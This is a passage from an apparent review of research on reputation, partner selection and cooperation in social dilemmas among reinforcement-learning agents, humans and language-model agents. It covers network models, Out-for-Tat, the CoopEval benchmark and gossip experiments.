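A COOPER agent can adapt to existing rules. Song and colleagues placed one among nine agents that defected unless their partner's score was above 0.5. It cooperated often enough to pass this threshold, and the others began to cooperate with it. They also began to cooperate with each other, because the COOPER agent's good ratings of them spread through the network. The COOPER agent had the same role here as the fixed agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' study.

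Populations of only COOPER agents had a harder task. They played a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a less favourable ratio than in the running example. The table gives the share of cooperation in a network with a few highly connected agents. Unless stated otherwise, there were ten agents, all scores started at 0, and the agents reported their scores truthfully.

| Condition | Cooperation |
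|---|---|
| Standard setting | 73% |
| All scores start at −1 | 56% |
| Scores start at random values | 48% |
| Agents may misreport scores | 47% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| All scores start at 1 | 38% |
| 60 agents | 34% |

The standard setting had the highest cooperation, so 73% is a favourable figure. The larger populations trained for the same number of steps as the small one, and more training might have helped them. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to cross a larger network.

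COOPER agents cooperated more than agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method, LR2 or two opponent-shaping methods, though the gain in the Coin Game was only moderate. Removing the part that combines neighbours' scores noticeably reduced cooperation in the donation game. Cooperation didn't emerge at all without the part that learns from encounters, because the agents then had only gossip that was no longer based on anyone's conduct.

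A rather strange rule emerged in the network where everyone is connected. Cooperation lowers the other agent's score by about 1, and defection raises it by about 1. Agents cooperate with partners whose score is above −0.3 and defect against those below −0.6. Two agents that start at 0 therefore both cooperate, then both defect, and keep alternating. Each averages 0.1 per encounter, half of what steady cooperation would give.

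Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, but the case they check doesn't establish that. In their example, B defects while A cooperates, then cooperates while A defects. B gets 0.5 and then −0.3, a total of 0.2, the same as it would have got by following the pattern. But B could defect in both encounters and get 0.5 and then 0. By the same rules, A would then cooperate again, so B could repeat this forever. If their description of the rule is right, always defecting earns B an average of 0.25 per encounter, compared with 0.1 for following the pattern, so the rule isn't an equilibrium.

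The scores here seem to help agents take turns more than they record who can be trusted. The pattern was different in the network used for the table, where agents with few connections almost always cooperated but sometimes defected after mutual cooperation. High cooperation among learners is therefore not enough to show that they have learned a reputation rule. It also matters what earns a good score and whether always defecting would leave an agent worse off.

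### Reputation in a task with many steps

In most of these games, an agent only chooses whether to help. In Clean Up, players move around a map and earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Everyone benefits, but each player would rather pick apples while others clean. The group also has to arrange who cleans, where and when.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2023) had groups of people and groups of artificial agents play this game. Players could tell each other apart in only one of the two conditions. Groups did better when members were identifiable, because players who cleaned could get credit for it. Concern for reputation also tended to make players take turns at the river instead of each keeping to a territory.

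The artificial agents reproduced this pattern, but the researchers had given them an extra reward for having a good reputation. The experiment therefore shows how agents with that motive behave in a complex task, but not how self-interested agents would learn the same behavior. The human results are better evidence that identification itself matters, because the researchers changed only what people could know about each other.

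### Reputation that changes how agents learn

In some recent models, reputation affects how agents learn instead of indicating whom to help. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. Each agent trained on a mixture of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff, with more weight on the average when the neighbours had better reputations.

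Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1. An agent that defected on a cooperator got 1 + b, while the cooperator lost b, so b measures the temptation to defect, not the benefit of help. The population could reach full cooperation when b was at most 0.42. Somewhat above this level, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At b = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on the random start. Cooperation also required agents to learn slowly and value the future highly.

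Zhao and colleagues train their agents on a reward that counts neighbours' gains, which already favours cooperation, though they stress that the game's own payoffs are unchanged. The agents don't use reputation to choose whom to help, since each sees only how many agents around it are cooperating. When an agent has a bad reputation, its neighbours become more selfish towards everyone, including innocent agents, whereas under indirect reciprocity they would refuse to help that particular agent.

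In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead let reputation determine how often an agent tries a random action. Agents explore more when their reputation is below their neighbours' average and less when it is above. For example, with a normal exploration rate of 10% and the model's strongest setting, an agent whose reputation is below that average by half the reputation scale explores 29% of the time, while one above it by the same amount explores about 3% of the time. Defectors therefore have more chances to discover cooperation, and established cooperators are less likely to defect by accident.

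Adaptive exploration increased cooperation, and it worked better when disreputable agents gained extra reputation from cooperating and reputable agents lost extra reputation from defecting. However, Li and colleagues also included reputation in the reward. As they gave reputation more weight, the population moved from a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors to almost full cooperation. Adaptive exploration helps such agents find cooperation sooner, but much of their incentive to keep cooperating comes from the reward for reputation.

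## Choosing, keeping and leaving partners in a network

Most of the models so far pair agents at random or keep the same two together for a whole game. Many agents instead deal with a limited set of others, such as regular customers, and can change that set over time. A network represents these relationships, with each agent as a node and a tie between any two agents that deal with each other. When ties last, an agent's neighbours may cooperate more or less than the population as a whole. This difference can make cooperation worthwhile even among agents that never retaliate.

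### Fixed networks

Suppose every agent has k neighbours and takes the same action towards all of them. A cooperator pays kc per round, and each neighbour receives b. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that cooperators then tend to spread if

b/c > k.

If agents have different numbers of neighbours, k is the average. The rule comes from a model in which a random agent occasionally drops its strategy and adopts a neighbour's, slightly favouring neighbours that earn more. Strategies therefore spread along ties, and cooperators end up next to each other. When a cooperator and a defector compete to replace the dropped strategy, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. It receives b more than the defector and gives up kc more, so it earns more if b > kc.

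With the running payoffs, the benefit is twice the cost, so cooperation narrowly fails even on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. With four neighbours, the benefit would have to be more than four times the cost for cooperation to succeed.

The rule assumes a large population with few ties per agent, and payoffs that only slightly affect who gets copied. It also depends on the order of events. If a successful agent is picked first and its strategy then replaces a random neighbour's, no ratio of b to c favours cooperators. Reinforcement learners improve their own rewards without copying other agents, so the rule need not apply to them.

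People don't seem to copy successful neighbours much either. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 1,229 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on two networks, a grid of 625 people with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 people with between 2 and 16 neighbours. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people cooperated at similar rates on both, 37% on the grid and 41% on the uneven network. Theorists had expected more cooperation on the uneven network. The players' choices depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on what they had done themselves.

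This experiment did not test b/c > k directly, because its payoffs don't split into a single b and c. A player got 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 otherwise, so defecting gained 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. In 2014, David Rand and colleagues varied b/c and the number of neighbours, and found that cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k and declined when it was not. Fixed networks can therefore support cooperation among people, but only when b/c is high or neighbours are few.

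### When people can change their neighbours

In *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let people change their ties. They recruited 785 participants online and divided them into 40 groups of about 20. A participant who cooperated lost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

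There were four conditions:

- The network stayed fixed.
- The computer reshuffled it at random after every round.
- The computer picked 10% of all pairs after every round, and one member of each pair could break their tie or create one.
- The same happened with 30% of all pairs.

Before deciding on a tie, participants learned what the other person had done in the previous round. Cooperation declined in the first three conditions but stayed high in the fourth. People tended to break ties with defectors and form ties with cooperators, so defectors could lose neighbours and cooperators could gain them. Ohtsuki's rule predicts the decline on the fixed network, because the benefit was twice the cost and participants had more than two neighbours on average.

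The failure of the 10% condition suggests that ties have to respond quickly. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which ties adjust at once. A tie's strength is the average of the two agents' cooperation rates, and agents copy others that earn more. A more cooperative agent has stronger ties, so it receives more help but also loses more by helping.

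In this model, when two agents' rates of cooperation average out to the population mean, the more cooperative one earns more if b > 3c. This matches the simulations, where adaptive ties made little difference below b = 3c and a large one above it. If everyone had equally strong ties to everyone else, all agents would receive the same help and defectors would earn more however large b was. The running payoffs again fall short.

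### Leaving a partner that defects

An agent that can leave its partner has an alternative to retaliating or forgiving. Under the simplest rule, Out-for-Tat, an agent stays only if both cooperated in the last round and otherwise looks for a new partner.

Leaving a cheat punishes it only if its next partner is likely to be worse than the one it lost. Suppose that a share p of the agents looking for a partner cooperate. With the trading payoffs, a cheat that moves from partner to partner gets 3 from a cooperator and 1 from a defector, an average of 1 + 2p. Two cooperators that stay together get 2 each, so moving around is less profitable than staying together if p is below one half. p often falls that low, because cooperators that find each other stop looking for partners and cheats keep having to look again.

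A cooperator still has to search for another cooperator. Each time it meets a cheat, it earns 0, when cheating would have earned it 1. Mistakes also send it back to the pool. If each action fails 5% of the time, two agents that always mean to cooperate stay together for only about ten rounds on average under Out-for-Tat.

The option to leave can also undermine reciprocity, because a cheat can avoid retaliation by leaving first. *Repeated games with partner choice*, a 2025 paper by Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, compared the two effects in evolutionary simulations. On balance, much more cooperation evolved when agents could leave, partly because cooperators ended up paired with each other.

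Refusing partners too readily can also be harmful. In early simulations by Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues (*Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*), most populations evolved to almost full cooperation. But when agents tolerated few defections, or lost little by being alone, some populations ended up with every agent isolated, which prevented cheating but also any gains from cooperation.

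### Why the agents have to differ

Out-for-Tat affects learning by changing which partners an agent meets after it cooperates. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) worked out when this is enough to make a policy-gradient learner cooperate more in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. Their payoffs are b for mutual cooperation, b + c for defecting on a cooperator, c for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Setting b = 2 and c = 1 gives the trading payoffs.

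Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it uses in every round, whatever happened before. In the simplest case, an episode lasts two rounds. Agent A meets a random partner, and after the first round a fixed rule determines whether A keeps that partner or gets a new random one.

Suppose half the agents cooperate with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9. A new partner then cooperates with probability 0.5. Under Out-for-Tat, if A cooperates in the first round, two things can happen:

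- With probability 0.5, the partner cooperates too and A keeps it. A partner that has just cooperated is nine times as likely to be a 0.9 agent as a 0.1 agent, so it cooperates again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
- Otherwise A gets a new partner, which cooperates with probability 0.5.

If A cooperates in the first round, its partner in the second round cooperates at an average rate of 0.66. If A defects, it always gets a new partner, so the average is 0.5. Cooperating raises the rate by 0.16.

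This figure is the variance of the agents' rates of cooperation, the average squared distance from their mean. Both rates are 0.4 away from 0.5, and 0.4² = 0.16. The same holds for any mix of agents. Cooperating in the first round therefore gains A an average of b × variance in the second. Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, so the total pressure towards cooperation is

b × variance − 2c.

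With b = 15 and c = 1, this is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, and agents learn to cooperate more. With b = 10 and c = 1, it is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and they learn to cooperate less.

If all agents cooperated half the time, the variance would be zero. A partner that had just cooperated would then be no better than a replacement, so A would gain nothing by keeping it. Out-for-Tat works by sorting partners, so it helps only when agents differ in how often they cooperate.

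Russell and colleagues compared four rules. The table applies them to the same mixed population.

| Rule | Second partner's cooperation if A cooperates first | If A defects first |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat (stay only if both defected) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Always stay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always switch | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In two-round episodes, Reverse Out-for-Tat creates exactly the same incentive as Out-for-Tat. An agent that defects risks having to stay with another defector, which it can avoid by cooperating.

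Always staying with the same partner has no effect because these agents ignore history. A's partner cooperates at the same rate in the second round whatever A did in the first. Staying together would matter a great deal with a tit-for-tat partner, which would copy A's first move. So a lasting tie supports cooperation only if the agents respond to each other's moves or if defecting can end the tie.

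The condition is demanding. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, reached only when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. The formula therefore gives a positive pressure towards cooperation in a two-round episode only if b/4 > 2c, or b > 8c. Russell and colleagues give b > 4c, which does not follow from their formula.

The lower figure does fit very long episodes. For an episode of H rounds, their proof guarantees pressure towards cooperation if

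(H − 1)(b × variance − c) > c.

For H = 2, this is the condition above. As H grows, it approaches b × variance > c, or b > 4c when the variance is as large as possible. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so cooperation might increase at lower ratios of b to c in long episodes.

The pressure also weakens as all agents cooperate more, because they become more alike and the variance falls. With b = 15 and c = 1, learning stops once the variance has dropped to 2/15. By then, the agents that started at 0.1 have reached about 0.21 and those that started at 0.9 have reached about 0.94. Average cooperation has risen only from 50% to 57%.

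These calculations describe average learning steps, but actual steps vary by chance, which can create the differences that Out-for-Tat needs. In simulations with 1,000 agents, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the agents began with a variance of 0.05, slightly less than the 0.067 that the formula requires. Out-for-Tat still split them into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected. When all agents began with the same probability of one half, a cooperative group could form if they learned in large steps, because larger steps make learning noisier and so increase the differences between agents.

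Out-for-Tat probably looks weaker than it is because replacement partners come from the whole population. In a real market, many cooperators would already have partners, so a good partner would be harder to replace.

### Learning whom to choose

Russell and colleagues imposed the rule for leaving, but other researchers let agents learn it. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) had each agent choose a partner in every round based on others' previous actions. An agent that defected gained immediately, but other agents could become less willing to choose it later. The agents learned to cooperate, whereas under random matching they mostly defected.

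Agents in that study learned whom to approach. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents learned when to leave a partner at the same time as they learned how to play. They discovered tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat, along with some new rules that also sustained cooperation.

In *Defection at First Sight* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini gave agents no prior information about new partners. The agents learned to stay at first, whatever their partner did, and switched to rules like Out-for-Tat in later rounds. Staying at first seems sensible because one action from a stranger is weak evidence, and a replacement would also be a stranger.

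Information about other agents matters more when an agent has to pick from a crowd. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much is needed. In each round, each of 30 Q-learners chose a partner, which could not refuse, and the pair played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent remembered only the last action it knew of for every other agent, and used this to decide whom to choose and how to play.

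When agents knew only how others had treated them personally, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when both the choosing agent and the chosen agent updated their estimates of whom to choose, rather than the choosing agent alone. But the most common outcome was still one agent exploiting another.

The researchers then let one random bystander watch each game. After about 17,000 episodes, more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents the figure was about 85%, and adding a second bystander raised it back above 90%. So, at least in groups of this size, most games can end in cooperation even when reputation doesn't reach everyone.

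Observers seem to help because they let agents change partners with less risk. An agent chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode without observers and 4.26 with one observer per game. Without observers, it also suffered when a familiar partner began to defect. Most agents came to play tit-for-tat, copying the last move they had seen a partner make, even if that move was against another agent. A defector could no longer count on escaping retaliation by choosing a new victim, because the new victim might have seen it defect.

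When agents explored at random more often, more of them adopted a policy of always cooperating. This gave defectors more agents to exploit, which kept mutual cooperation below 80%.

*Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) applied learning to the ties in a large network. Agents could treat each neighbour differently. At set intervals, an agent that had cooperated with a defecting neighbour could cut the tie, based on the total reward it had received from that neighbour. Clusters of cooperators formed quickly when agents could rewire often, but moderately long intervals could suppress cooperation. A fixed rule, rather than learning, determined whom agents approached next. It directed frequent cooperators to other cooperators and frequent defectors to other defectors, so the researchers had built in some of the sorting.

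### Network shape and the partner's identity

The shape of a fixed network seems to matter for reinforcement learners. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners, which use neural networks to estimate values, on 300 artificial networks. In each encounter, an agent met a random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last action. The benefit of cooperating was five times its cost.

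Networks with more ties ended with more mutual defection. When every pair of agents had the same probability of being connected, most networks with a probability above 20% ended in complete mutual defection. Cooperation survived better on networks with a long average path, meaning that many ties separate two typical agents.

Dense networks also have short paths, so these two explanations are hard to separate. One set of networks helps because they all averaged four neighbours per agent. The researchers started with regular rings and redirected a varying share of the ties at random, which created shortcuts. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path was longer than 3.5 ties and exceeded 90% when it was shorter than 3.

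The rule for fixed networks predicts cooperation in all of these cases, since b/c (5) exceeded k (4), so it doesn't carry over to these learners. Path length may not be the cause, because redirecting ties also makes an agent's neighbours less likely to know each other.

In a second experiment, every agent could choose any other as its partner, and some agents also saw a number identifying the partner. When agents saw only the partner's last action, adding this number reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. When they saw five or ten past actions, they cooperated with each other more than half the time even with the number, and the difference from agents without it was no longer statistically significant.

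Son and colleagues explain that identities let defectors find agents that always cooperate and avoid those that retaliate. Identities therefore made the group worse off, as in Weis and colleagues' experiments, where agents that knew whom they were facing ended up defecting. A longer record reduces this effect, perhaps because agents can then recognise a habitual defector. Whether identification helps seems to depend on what else agents know. In McKee and colleagues' river-cleaning game, people cooperated more when others could identify them.

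### Language models in place of people

Experiments with hundreds of people are expensive, so researchers would like to use language models instead. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested the idea by repeating Gracia-Lázaro's experiment with the same networks and payoffs. They called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent saw its neighbours' last choices and payoffs before choosing.

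The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid, which behaved very differently. They continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the people's. The table compares this model with the people. In the reshuffled conditions, agents had new neighbours in every round. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
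|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% | 17 points | 29% | 7 points |
| Uneven network | 41% | 16 points | 31% | 15 points |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29% | 21 points | 24% | 5 points |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32% | 21 points | 36% | 9 points |

The model reproduced several group patterns. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of a fixed network made little difference. But the match on the grid is weak evidence, because the researchers picked this model for its resemblance to the people there. The model missed one pattern. On the uneven network, people cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing, while the model cooperated more.

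Individual agents behaved too much alike. Some people almost always cooperated and others almost never did, but in three of the four conditions the model's agents mostly cooperated at rates close to their average. The exception was the fixed uneven network, perhaps because agents with 2 neighbours and agents with 16 received quite different inputs. Varying the model's sampling randomness across agents didn't make them more varied on the grid, and a second model, Qwen 3, also produced too little variety.

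The agents also followed different rules from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, and the relationship was roughly linear. The agents' responses to their neighbours were often steeper. On the grid, an agent that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated, the reverse of what people did. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made the population more like the human one in some respects, but it did not correct these differences in the rules.

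Such errors matter when predicting what would happen under a different network or a new rule for changing partners. Out-for-Tat, for example, depends on differences between agents, so a simulated population with too little variety could make it look less effective than it would be among people.

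## What tests of language-model agents show

Most of the artificial agents in the earlier sections either followed fixed rules or learned by playing thousands of games. A language model reads a description of the game and has to work out that cheating now may lose it more later than it gains. The network experiment with Llama 4 tested whether such agents behave like people. Companies may soon let agents deal with each other, and for that use it matters more whether the agents cooperate when cooperating is in their own interest.

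### One benchmark, four dilemmas

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares several arrangements that give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points. The instructions called the actions "A0" and "A1" and did not name the game, so that models would be less likely to recite a textbook answer. The newest of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

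The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma with the trading payoffs.
- The investment game described earlier.
- A public goods game, in which three agents each keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each gains by slightly undercutting a high price.

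In the repetition condition, agents played with the same partners and saw their last three rounds together. In the simple reputation condition, they met new partners and saw the last three rounds of each partner's earlier games. With higher-order reputation, agents also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, and so on. The continuation probability was 0.8.

For comparison, the researchers tested two arrangements that rely on outside enforcement. A mediator plays for every agent that delegates to it, following a published plan such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. A contract commits agents to payments that depend on their actions, which can make cheating unprofitable.

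The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Investment | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
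| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, where the score equals the share of cooperative moves, repetition raised cooperation from 10% to 77%. Without any mechanism, most models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games.

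Repetition worked much less well in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of both games, although they would meet the same partners again. The successful programs in Axelrod's tournaments never defected first. In a group of three, one early defector can also spoil cooperation for the other two, because an agent that retaliates by keeping its point punishes the other cooperator as well as the defector.

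Contracts had the highest average, which is unsurprising because an agent that has accepted a well-designed contract loses as soon as it cheats. Other agents don't have to remember what it did or retaliate.

Research on earlier models is now mostly of historical interest. Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Fontana and colleagues found that earlier models were more forgiving than people typically are.

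In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in games of ten rounds. The models defected more near the end, as people often do. Their cooperation also depended on the size of the payoffs, even though multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change any player's best action. Changing the wording, or switching the language from English to Vietnamese, sometimes made as much difference as changing the model. CoopEval's scores might therefore change with different instructions.

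### Why reputation fell short

Weak incentives do not explain the low scores for reputation. Suppose an agent cheats in the prisoner's dilemma and every partner that sees this in its record cheats it in return. The agent gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next three rounds that takes place. At δ = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, so three rounds of history are enough to deter cheating.

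Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition and higher-order reputation can both sustain cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough and agents see the full history. For agents that see only the last few rounds, as in the experiments, the researchers proved only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, so agents might not want to carry out the threats that support it.

Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as in other repeated games, so the proof does not show that agents will cooperate. The difference between 0.59 and 0.23 therefore seems to come from how well the models settle on the better equilibrium. There are several possible reasons why this is harder among strangers.

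Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models gave for their decisions. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended, far more than under the other arrangements. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when nobody had a record yet, all models except the two Gemini versions defected between 50% and 100% of the time. After that, agents defected in 80% to 100% of cases when their partner had just defected. In a group that starts like this, the records quickly fill with defections, and an agent that tries to cooperate has to get a new partner to cooperate each round.

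The models also lacked a shared norm for interpreting a record. Under simple reputation, an agent that punishes a cheat looks like a cheat, which is the flaw in image scoring. Higher-order records contain enough information to distinguish punishers from cheats, but nobody told the models to use it that way. The models did not mention reciprocity in their explanations under reputation, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

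That last comparison is partly misleading, because partners lack a record only in the first round, so cooperation may have declined over time. Still, a good record must bring a substantial reward to make cooperation worthwhile. If partners look only at an agent's last action and δ = 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the next partner at least 62.5 percentage points more likely to cooperate. An agent has little reason to protect its record if its partners are reluctant to cooperate even with agents that cooperate.

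Changing partners alone does not seem to confuse the models. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gave a payoff of 5. Average payoffs rose from 3.67 without any mechanism to 4.79 with repetition, 4.96 with simple reputation and 4.89 with higher-order reputation. Reputation did at least as well as repetition when agents had nothing to gain by cheating.

The third possible reason is that models handle long histories badly. To test this, the researchers varied the number of visible rounds and the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

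| δ and visible rounds | Repetition | Simple reputation | Higher-order reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, two rounds | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 0.8, three rounds | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.8, four rounds | 85% | 42% | 41% |
| 0.7, three rounds | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.9, three rounds | 84% | 32% | 41% |

Records of two rounds worked better than records of three, but records of four did no worse than records of three, so this is only weak evidence that longer records do harm. It is also unclear whether higher-order information hurts, because it did better than simple reputation in two of the five settings, and most of the difference between their overall averages comes from the investment game.

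Under simple reputation, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as δ, the chance of another round, rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although theory predicts that a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

The scoring method may explain part of this. Each game ran for a fixed number of rounds instead of ending at random, and the score gave later rounds less weight, according to how likely a randomly ending game was to reach them. The first round therefore counts for about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7, but for little more than 10% at δ = 0.9. Agents that cooperate 80% of the time in the first round and 30% afterwards, whatever δ is, would score about 45% at δ = 0.7 and 36% at δ = 0.9.

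Claude did best at δ = 0.8, where Gemini without reasoning did worst. Higher-order reputation showed no steady trend. Chance may explain some of these results, since each combination of models ran only three times.

When the game was repeated, cooperation hardly depended on δ. With these payoffs, cooperation is risk-dominant at all three values of δ, so this result does not mean that the models ignore the future. A test at δ = 0.3, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, would be more informative.

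### When better-scoring models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The population starts with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows or shrinks depending on how its payoff against the current mix compares with the others'. If one model keeps earning 0.3 more than another, its share grows by about 3% per step relative to the other's, and after 100 steps the ratio between their shares is 20 times what it was.

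Without any mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the models that sometimes cooperated were outcompeted. With repetition, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99. A model that exploits others or fails to cooperate can score fairly well in a mixed population, but its score falls once its victims have disappeared and the remaining models retaliate. In the public goods game, for example, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen would have scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 against the final population, whose members scored almost 1 with each other.

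The simulation assumes that each model always behaves as it did in the original games and that no new model enters, such as one trained to exploit the survivors. The shaping experiments with Gemma 2 showed that language models can learn this kind of exploitation. The rise to 0.99 is therefore good evidence that repetition rewards the more cooperative of these six models, but weaker evidence about a market in which developers keep adapting their models.

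The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because an agent's payoff then depends on the whole group, not only on its current partner. It is unknown whether selection would also repair the weakest arrangement.

### Judging one another in words

If missing norms are the problem, letting agents judge each other might help. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game in which no pair met twice. In each round, a donor decided whether to help a recipient, and only the recipient saw the choice. The recipient then published a short message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. All agents could read the full log of messages, and each donor became a recipient in the next round.

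The instructions described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. If everyone else helps only agents without a reported refusal, helping is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least c/b, the same condition as with grim trigger. The discount factor was 0.99, and there was no known last round. The table shows the share of donors that helped.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
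|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Zhu and colleagues count the last four as reasoning models. These models followed the incentives closely. They never helped without gossip, rarely helped when the game had a known last round, and generally helped more when future rewards counted for more. Some chat models helped even when they had nothing to gain. These results go against the idea that better reasoning makes models less cooperative, and against CoopEval's odd finding about δ.

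Using words seems to help language models cooperate. When recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1, with no explanation of what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Q-learners also have difficulty agreeing on what a label means, but a language model has already learned that criticism is bad. Even when the instructions explained the numbers, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages, perhaps because a message can also give the reason an action was wrong.

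Gossip depends on honest reports, but in this equilibrium a recipient's report doesn't affect its future payoff, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. This is a weak basis for trust, given that the agents in Shi and colleagues' games broke about half of their own announcements. In practice, most models praised cooperation. When they saw a refusal, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while chat models tended to comment neutrally.

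The gossip study shows that language models can sustain cooperation among strangers, which CoopEval's reputation scores might lead one to doubt. It only partly settles that doubt, because its main results compare one model at a time, apparently in groups of that model alone. Copies of a model probably agree on what deserves criticism, so they may not need to work out a norm. CoopEval mixed six models, which might interpret the same record differently.

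Zhu and colleagues' agents could also read the whole log instead of three rounds, and they were told that future agents might act on the messages. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor per run, too few to tell whether cooperation would last. The most direct test would be to add gossip to CoopEval's mixed groups and change nothing else.

### Reputations remembered from game to game

Agents can also form reputations without a public log, by remembering each other. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five language-model agents play repeated games of *The Resistance: Avalon*. Players secretly belong to a good or an evil side and choose teams, which the evil players try to sabotage. The agents remembered each other's roles and behavior from earlier games.

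The agents used these memories without any rule for assigning reputations. One agent was wary of trusting early success too much, which had been a mistake in the previous game. Agents also described the same player differently depending on its role, for example as straightforward when good and subtle when evil. Players with a high reputation got onto teams 46% more often.

This experiment tests whether reputations form and influence the choice of partners, which CoopEval assumes by giving every agent a record. It does not test whether reputation makes selfish agents cooperate. The game assigns roles at random each time, so a player that sabotaged a team in the last game was following its role and is no more likely than anyone else to be evil in the next one. Remembering how a player behaves in each role is useful, but a general reputation for trustworthiness could easily mislead other players.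 The 46% figure is also a correlation, so a third factor, such as how persuasively a player talks, might raise both its reputation and its chance of selection.

### When people play with machines

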